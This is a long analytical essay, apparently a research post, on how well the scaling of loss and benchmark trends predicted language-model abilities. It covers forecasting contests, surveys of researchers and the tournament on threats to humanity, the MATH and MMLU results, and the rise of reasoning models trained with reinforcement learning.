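Because pretraining loss is an average, a large gain in one skill may barely change it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the model's probability for the right token there rises from 1 to 99 percent. The model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but the average loss falls by only ln 99 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.00005, which is too small for anyone to notice.

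During the 2021 argument over whether GPT-3 fit the trend, Gwern suggested in a comment on *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports the idea that averaging discards useful information. It trained a network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens, and the network did 44 percent better than formulas that used only the average loss.

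### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models was not enough to predict such an ability. GPT-3's three-digit addition fits the definition, since accuracy rose from under 10 percent to 80 percent between its two largest versions. Before such a rise, scores stay flat as models get larger, so a forecaster has no trend to extend.

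In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that researchers typically see emergence when they use an all-or-nothing score, and that a continuous measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, would show steady improvement.

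Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss on these tokens | Average tokens right, out of 20 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |
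| 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% |

If the test gave partial credit, the score would rise from 80 to 99 percent, which would not look like a jump. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would get about one in a million answers entirely right. On a test with a few hundred questions, it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that had learned nothing.

The reply shows that a sudden rise in a score doesn't prove that the model changed suddenly. It also shows that a model can improve a lot while its score stays at zero, so a forecaster should look for a finer measure before giving up on forecasting from a flat score.

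But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. One wrong token can stop a program from running, which makes the correct tokens useless to someone who needs a working program. People who rely on AI for such tasks will experience a jump even if the probability of getting each token right rose smoothly.

The scoring rule also can't explain all of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. The sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four digits. Even if we treat each digit as a separate step that must be right, accuracy per digit must have risen from at most 56 percent in the smaller model to about 95 percent in the larger one. The all-or-nothing score exaggerated this improvement, but the improvement was still very large for a single increase in model size.

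Some jumps persist on continuous measures. Snell and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also describes evidence from training the same model several times from different random starting points. The resulting copies can fall into two groups, one that has learned a skill and one that has not.

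*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and no other option more than 0.15. A larger model gives the right option 0.30 but a wrong one 0.35. The larger model does better on the continuous measure, the probability of the right option, but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

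Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were completely right, forecasters would still have had the difficult job of choosing the right measure for each task and predicting how it would change. The 2023 argument mostly concerned jumps that had already happened.

### Predicting scores in advance

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 post by Lukas Finnveden, was an early public attempt to forecast test scores from a loss curve. Finnveden rescaled the scores of the eight sizes of GPT-3 so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible score, then plotted them against each model's loss. Finnveden used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to predict the loss of larger models, and extrapolated the scores with both straight lines and S-shaped curves, expecting the lines to be too optimistic near the maximum score and the S-curves to be somewhat pessimistic.

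Most task categories, from translation to reading comprehension, improved at surprisingly similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions written specifically to fool language models. In arithmetic and unscrambling, scores did not improve at all across the smaller models, then rose very fast in the larger ones. Finnveden judged that none of the three followed a straight line.

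In 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compares them with the S-curves Finnveden had fitted to GPT-3 alone:

| Category | PaLM compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| Average | on trend |
| Common sense, reading | on trend |
| SuperGLUE (a set of language tests) | above |
| Filling in missing words or endings | below |
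| Working out what a pronoun refers to | below |
| Factual questions | below |

Finnveden was cautious about the accurate average because the category weights were arbitrary. PaLM's developers also had two more years of research to draw on, so PaLM should arguably have beaten a trend based on GPT-3. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden had to infer it from PaLM's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The forecast was still respectable, given that PaLM had three times as many parameters as any model the forecast was based on.

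Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tests the method more systematically. Epoch AI fitted curves to the results of weaker models, then checked how far the curves' predictions missed the results of stronger ones. It found total scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, "fairly predictable" from compute. Totals are easier to predict than their parts because errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each missed by 20 points, in independent directions, their average would miss by only about 4 points. A forecaster can therefore predict a total correctly and still be badly wrong about which tasks a model will master.

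The most impressive forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula above to predict the model's final loss very accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on the company's own code, which it also used for the loss record it published in 2026.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems, it used

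−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm helps because it distinguishes between very low rates. A small model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will nearly always fail a normal test, but a researcher who lets it try many thousands of times can measure the rate and watch it improve.

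OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The report shows results for only the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It states that the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This is strong evidence that researchers can forecast the growth of an ability that small models already have to some degree, but it is not evidence about problems that small models never solve, because the method requires at least one success on each problem. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar law to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and finds that the number of attempts allowed affects how predictable the results are.

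Outsiders couldn't use OpenAI's forecasts, since the company published them together with GPT-4 in March 2023. It also didn't publish any forecast for the exams that attracted most of the attention. Some trends also reversed, such as the one on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

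### Looking for an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability that a model did not yet have. They relied on the observation that if a model can't do a task from a prompt, fine-tuning it briefly on examples of the task may produce some success, as if it were a stronger model. With more examples, weaker models begin to succeed too.

They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described the start of an ability with a bent line:

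score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B, the score from guessing, until the model's loss L falls below E, and then it rises with slope A. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and estimated how E depended on that number. They then extended the relationship down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate the loss at which a model that is prompted without fine-tuning should begin to succeed. They checked this estimate against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

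The estimate came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks the researchers tried. To see how early the method could work, they repeated it with models that had less and less training until it failed. The last column converts the results into time, assuming the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year.

| Task | Compute ahead | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
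| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Their standard of success was rather generous. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a model needs nearly three times as much compute to lower its loss from 2.0 to 1.9. A prediction could therefore be wrong by about that factor and still count as a success, though many were much closer.

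Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers estimated that a larger model trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

This is the closest these studies came to an early warning of a new ability. But it works on one task at a time, and only for someone who has already thought of the task and has examples of it. A developer in 2019 could have used it to predict few-shot addition, if they had thought to test addition. It would be much less useful for predicting an ability nobody had tested.

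### Why recent studies disagree

The success of Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, came from a carefully controlled set of 130 experiments. They modelled accuracy directly as a function of compute,

−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. This worked about three times better than first predicting the loss and then predicting accuracy from it, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. In other words, even when benchmark scores were predictable, loss was not the best route to them.

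The law also depended on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained similar models only on general web text, accuracy on general questions still followed a smooth curve, but accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Using more compute would not have helped them find out which skills models could learn from the data.

Lourie, Hu and Cho collected existing results, including those for 28 tasks without a predictable trend. As models improved, some scores on these tasks fell, while others rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices per question.

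The two results are compatible. Forecasts are fairly reliable when the task, data and training method stay the same and models have already begun to improve. The less favourable result is more relevant to a jump in generality, since new abilities are by definition those at which earlier models did no better than chance.

### What a forecaster could have listed

Someone in mid-2020 who knew exactly how low the loss of OpenAI's models would be in each of the next three years could have forecast average scores on the tests in the GPT-3 paper fairly well. They could also have been confident that larger models would keep improving. But the smooth improvement was a poor guide to when a jump would come, because the loss curve looked much the same whether or not a jump happened that year.

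Many important abilities had no test yet. OpenAI released both HumanEval and GSM8K in 2021, so in 2020 there were no scores on them to extrapolate. A new benchmark didn't guarantee a good forecast either. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced the MATH benchmark and extrapolated progress on it, but the forecast proved far too pessimistic.

Finnveden's 2020 post shows what a careful person could add by judgement. None of the tests involved programming, but Finnveden assumed it would improve along with other language tasks, because GPT-3 could already write some code. Finnveden also suggested that a model with nearly perfect scores could easily learn to handle customer service, schedule meetings, summarise papers and find errors in code. This was a good list, and it came from looking at what GPT-3 could do and thinking about what the tests required. The loss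 curve contributed only a rough idea of how large a model would be needed. Finnveden thought that even excellent scores would provide little direct evidence about whether a model could plan over the long term or come up with new scientific ideas.

The curve also left out later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can change a model's scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

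There is evidence that loss and abilities are related. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite findings that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical losses and quite different scores. If the relationship holds even roughly, GPT-4's loss largely determined what it could do before fine-tuning, and forecasters lacked a table showing which abilities come with which loss. Researchers can fill in part of this table for tasks they already know. In particle physics, for example, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that compute predicts loss and loss predicts performance on two standard tasks, but warns that this is no evidence about arbitrary new questions. For those, someone has to train a model to the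 lower loss and test what it can do.

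## ChatGPT and GPT-4: what forecasters expected in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Hardly anyone had made a checkable forecast about GPT-3, but by 2022 several groups had published forecasts with numbers and dates, most of which were too low. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reviewed them in 2023 and concluded that progress in language models had surprised almost everyone, including machine-learning researchers and superforecasters (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments). But the errors varied a great deal, and a few forecasts were good.

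### Two hard tests

The best-documented forecasts concern two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Many came from free practice material for real exams. Workers recruited online got 34.5 percent right. The usual figure of about 90 percent for human experts is the paper's estimate, based on top candidates' exam scores where available and educated guesses otherwise.

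The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. The largest did much better, but its scores ranged from 69 percent on US foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry. It was especially weak at calculation. It could list the order of operations correctly, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

MATH tests this weakness. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (the answer is 7). The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely helps. Six university students each spent an hour on 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International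 Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

The best language model, the largest GPT-2, scored 6.9 percent after extra training on mathematics. The smallest GPT-2, with about a fifteenth as many parameters, scored 5.4 percent. A fifteenfold increase in size had therefore added 1.5 points, and getting from 6.9 to 40 percent would take about 22 more such increases:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 15²² ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

This matches the figure in the paper. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹² parameters, so Hendrycks and colleagues called the prospect impractical and concluded that good results would probably require new algorithms.

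Hendrycks and colleagues also found some evidence that models could improve without being made larger. Training on a large set of mathematics exercises helped a small model about as much as making it 130 times larger, but adding text from a mathematics question-and-answer site brought no further gain. Letting GPT-2 write out a solution before answering lowered its score to 5.3 percent, probably because early mistakes threw off the rest of the solution. They thought that written-out solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes.

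### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prizes. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best published scores, as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025, on four benchmarks, two of which Steinhardt had worked on. They gave probability distributions, which show how confident they were.

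| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that participants had considered 90 percent likely. Participants had expected MATH scores of 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years early. On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored about ten points above the forecast. Scores had risen by about 1.1 points a month since GPT-3, so the gap was equal to nine or ten months of progress.

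Steinhardt had expected even less. In 2021 he called the forecast for MATH in 2025 surprisingly high, and he believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. Nobody had recorded his colleagues' views in advance, though, so that comparison rests on his impression.

The size of the MATH error depends partly on luck, because the best score on a fixed date depends on when someone attempts the benchmark as well as on what models can do. Google published the 50.3 percent result on 30 June 2022, the day the contest's first round closed. Until then the best published score was 6.9 percent. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high, and the underestimate would have shown up only in the 2023 round.

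### How Google reached 50 percent

The result came from Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues made the model from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, without changing the network's design (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022).

| Version | MATH score |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8% |
| with further training on mathematical text | 33.6% |
| with a majority vote among 64 solutions | 50.3% |

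The further training used web pages and scientific papers. Earlier collections of web text had often lost the formulas, but Google's researchers kept them intact. They also put four worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out its reasoning step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

For the majority vote, the model attempts each problem many times and submits its most common final answer. If it is right 30 percent of the time, about 19 of 64 attempts will give the correct answer. The other 45 are usually spread over many different wrong answers, so the correct answer is still the most common.

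Hendrycks and colleagues were about right that larger models alone wouldn't solve MATH. Extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives a score of about 10 percent, close to PaLM's 8.8. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1 percent, better than a PaLM with more than 60 times as many parameters. But their conclusion misled readers by suggesting that the alternative to scaling would be difficult. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the main novelty of their Minerva work as a dataset.

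Forecasters trying to anticipate this in August 2021 could have known that mathematical training data was very useful and that generating many solutions helped with programming problems. Chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting and PaLM all came out in 2022. All of this information was public by that spring, but there is no record of anyone combining it into a forecast.

Anyone with access to the latest model that OpenAI offered to the public could also have made a simpler check by testing it on MATH. When Google's researchers did so, it scored 19.1 percent, nearly three times the published record.

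Even without foreseeing any of these methods, forecasters in 2021 had reason to be less confident. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and scores on new benchmarks often rise abruptly once more people work on them. On LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3 percent in the paper that introduced the test to 49 percent within about a year. That history would have justified a much wider range for MATH than Hypermind's participants gave, though not a forecast of 50 percent.

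### A better second round

In July 2022, soon after Minerva appeared, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best scores for June 2023. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, sets out the reasoning. For MATH, the group looked at the question in several ways:

- The best score had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Progress usually slows after a first large gain, so the group assumed 60 percent of that pace, which gives about 71 percent.
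- The group listed possible improvements. A better way to choose among solutions might add 8 points, more training about 5 and a better-trained base model about 4. If a large company made a serious attempt, the median gain would be 21 points, which also gives 71 percent.
- Perhaps nobody would make a serious attempt. Major language models had been appearing at a rate of about 1.7 a year, which implies an 18 percent chance (e^(−1.7)) of none in the next year. After allowing for work aimed specifically at mathematics, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at about 12 percent.

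After a small adjustment towards the Metaculus forecast, the final median forecast was 73 percent, with an 80 percent range from 55 to 90. The actual result was 69.6 percent, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. The median forecast for MMLU was 82 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) calculates that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of these forecasts. Two results are too few to establish that a forecaster is well calibrated, but the reasoning behind the forecasts also proved fairly accurate. Most of the improvement seemed to come from sources on the list, although Steinhardt had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data.

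Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, and Hypermind did worse. Its median for MMLU was 72.5 percent, which Steinhardt had criticised at the time with a short calculation. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5 percent, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19 ÷ 57 = 74.2

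So Hypermind's forecast for the following year was below what existing methods could already achieve.

Steinhardt also noticed that Minerva could solve more problems than its score suggested. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 43 percent by majority vote, but at least 68 percent of problems had a correct solution among its 256 attempts. This kind of gap is a useful early signal because it shows which problems a model could solve if it were better at selecting its correct solutions.

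GPT-4's MMLU score was modestly ahead of the trend. It was about six months ahead of a line drawn from GPT-3 through Chinchilla and extended by a year. With log-odds instead of percentages, it was about 13 months ahead. That is similar to GPT-3's lead on the older language tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects and OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned GPT-4 for it, so the score is much better evidence of generality than the MATH score of Minerva, which Google had trained specifically for mathematics.

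### The 2022 survey of researchers

In summer 2022, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, with the same questions and about 740 respondents. ChatGPT came out roughly three months after the survey closed. The table shows some of the median forecasts and the year Alexander judged that AI reached each milestone.

| Milestone | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2027 | 2022 |
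| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2025 | 2021 |
| Win at poker | 2027 | 2019 |

Nine milestones came earlier than the respondents expected, and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90 percent range. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT alone reached five milestones that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

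Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, ChatGPT often made up facts, so it's not obvious that it answered factual questions better than an expert. The mistakes about what AI had already done are harder to excuse. AI had already won at poker and written simple Python programs when the survey went out, but the median respondent expected both to take several more years. Many researchers evidently did not follow progress outside their own specialities.

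The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks was hardly more informative than the dates they gave. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. Respondents again expected AI to succeed at the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so by mid-2023.

As in 2016, no question asked whether a single program might reach several milestones at once.

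Forecasters on Metaculus reacted earlier. According to Alexander, their median date for a general AI system fell sharply around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, and barely moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4. One participant explained that PaLM showed Google could improve its language models almost automatically by spending more money. The forecasters had drawn a conclusion from the technical papers seven months before ChatGPT made the news. But their median had also fallen by some 20 years after GPT-3 and then risen by about 15 for no clear reason, so one well-timed move is only modest evidence of skill.

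### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, from pandemics to AI. It had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*). They worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. The experts came from many fields, so few of them knew AI well. Some of the AI forecasts attributed to "domain experts" come from only five or nine people.

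One question in the tournament was directly about generality. Forecasters predicted when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060, and the median AI expert said 2046. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT did not meet all four conditions.

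In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by then. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
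| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast all four results more accurately, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. Better language models improved all four results, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

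The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all 38 questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields.

### Why were the forecasts too low?

More effort, better pay and better software would not have prevented the low forecasts. The Hypermind prizes came to about $20 per participant for each question, and the website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a single forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50 percent in 2026.

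A more serious candidate is that forecasters failed to extrapolate spending. In the tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence predicted that the cost would pass $1 billion by 2025. Participants who gave low figures argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. This was a reasonable argument, since AlphaGo Zero had remained the largest training run from 2017 until 2021. But by the usual formula, PaLM had already taken roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3. An increase from $10 million in 2022 to $180 million in 2030 would mean that costs doubled only about every two years.

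The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026. If chips cost $2 an hour and run at 40 percent of their full speed, a run of that size costs about $140 million. By this rough estimate, spending had probably reached the range forecast for 2030 at least four years early.

This mistake helps explain why people underestimated GPT-4, which was mostly a product of greater scale. But it can't explain the errors of June 2022, because Minerva's gain came mainly from data and voting, and Chinchilla had used no more compute than its predecessor, Gopher.

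Anchoring on current scores fits the 2022 errors better. Hypermind showed participants the current score next to the question, and a participant who commented on Steinhardt's results suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed people. The low MMLU forecast in the second round fits that suspicion. So does the first stage of the tournament, in which superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent, although Minerva had already reached 50 percent. But Steinhardt thinks they hadn't taken Minerva into account, and their later forecasts were much higher. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the Hypermind participants of 2021 expected MATH scores to rise more than sevenfold by 2025.

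Another suggestion is that superforecasters defer to one another. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's review had found them surprisingly prone to groupthink, and there is some evidence for this from the tournament. According to Hadshar, the spread of superforecasters' dates for the general system shrank by 38 percent over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent. The experts began with much higher figures for training costs and lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts worse.

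However, people also converge when they share good arguments, and the spread among nine experts is very noisy. Deference also can't be the main cause, because Hypermind participants made the same kind of error without working in teams.

The explanation I find most convincing is that forecasters relied on habits that work well in slower fields. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, where the safest guess is often that little will change. In the tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the tournament's questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Someone who had learned from such questions to distrust dramatic forecasts would usually have been right, but would have badly underestimated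 progress in language models.

The tournament's climate forecasts complicate this account because they were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants were evidently willing to predict rapid change in some technologies, but they had trouble judging which ones would change rapidly, and experience in other fields helped little.

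### Did forecasters improve?

Earlier forecasts do not seem to have consistently underestimated AI progress. Researchers' forecasts from 2016 had erred about equally often in both directions, although language milestones tended to come earlier than predicted. In July 2021, just before Steinhardt's first contest, an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes that evidence as inconclusive. A forecaster trying to learn from past errors in 2021 would therefore have had no clear reason to predict faster progress, and some reason to predict slower progress.

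After 2022, forecasters had a clear reason to expect faster progress, and they adjusted their forecasts. One explanation written for the tournament cited the MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Steinhardt's second round of forecasts was much better than the first. The experts' formal forecasts were also much better than the casual opinions he had heard from colleagues.

The improvement seems to have lasted for a while. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were less accurate on simple computer tasks, where they expected 60 percent and the result was 72.6, and least accurate on cybersecurity, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82. These errors were far smaller than the one on MATH,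 but forecasters had again expected too little.

In 2026, even people who had studied the earlier errors were still underestimating AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes predictions made that January for the whole year. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative.

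## Reasoning models and the faster trend from 2024

The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 were mostly about how much language models would improve with greater size or better training. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and scores began to rise for another reason. These models write out long reasoning before they answer, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

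### How a reasoning model learns

Training starts from an ordinary pretrained language model. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a contest question or a program that has to pass certain tests, and writes several solutions. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each solution then gets a credit of

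credit = its own reward − average reward of the group

which DeepSeek also rescales. If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that every step of the right solutions becomes more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore builds on things the pretrained model can already do now and then.

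Training makes any habit that leads to right answers more common, such as checking a step or starting again, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. One of DeepSeek's models learned this way without any worked examples. Its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training, and its solutions grew longer. Longer solutions use more test-time compute. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a solution of 10,000 tokens takes about 100 times as much computation as a reply of 100.

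OpenAI has published less about its method, but *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results for o1. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 24 percent, according to Epoch AI. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python software, the best score rose from 55 to 71.7 percent.

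### Signs before o1

The parts of this method were public by the spring of 2022. AlphaGo had already shown that a game program plays much better if it can search before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much compute during play could make up for less training compute in small programs that played Hex, a board game. A program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well if it had about 15 times as much compute during the game. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most written tasks lack.

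Writing out its working slightly lowered GPT-2's score on MATH, but by 2022 doing so helped larger models a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that PaLM solved 18 percent of the school math problems in GSM8K when it answered directly, and 57 percent when the examples in the prompt included their working.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closest to the later method. The researchers had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size on CommonsenseQA. Minerva's results were a reason to expect more from this method. Even when the majority vote across its 256 attempts was wrong, at least one attempt was often correct, so there were plenty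 of correct solutions to learn from.

These clues correctly pointed to test-time compute, but they did not single out the way of using it that succeeded. Taken literally, AlphaGo and the Hex results suggested building an explicit search around a language model. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) did this with great success on a few puzzles, but DeepSeek later tried an AlphaGo-style search for R1 and could not make it work at scale.

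At least two people wrote down the general conclusion in advance. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professional poker players, announced that he was joining OpenAI to look for a general version of the methods that let game programs spend time computing before a move. He thought the benefits could be huge, even if each answer cost 1,000 times as much. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that language models could not yet make use of long stretches of reasoning. Using Jones's exchange rate, he estimated that 10,000 times more test-time compute might be worth about as much as 1,000 times more pretraining, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

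Both predictions were public, as the test requires, and concerned language models in general rather than mathematics alone. Neither gave a date or a benchmark score for this advance. Both men had ties to the company developing it, so their confidence may have been based partly on information outsiders didn't have.

### How large was the break?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. At 6 points a year, the best score in December would have been about 133, but the full version of o1 scored 142.7, about 1.6 years ahead of that trend.

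The estimate depends heavily on the earlier rate. The best score rose by only about 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024, and at that pace o1 was nearly four years ahead of the trend.

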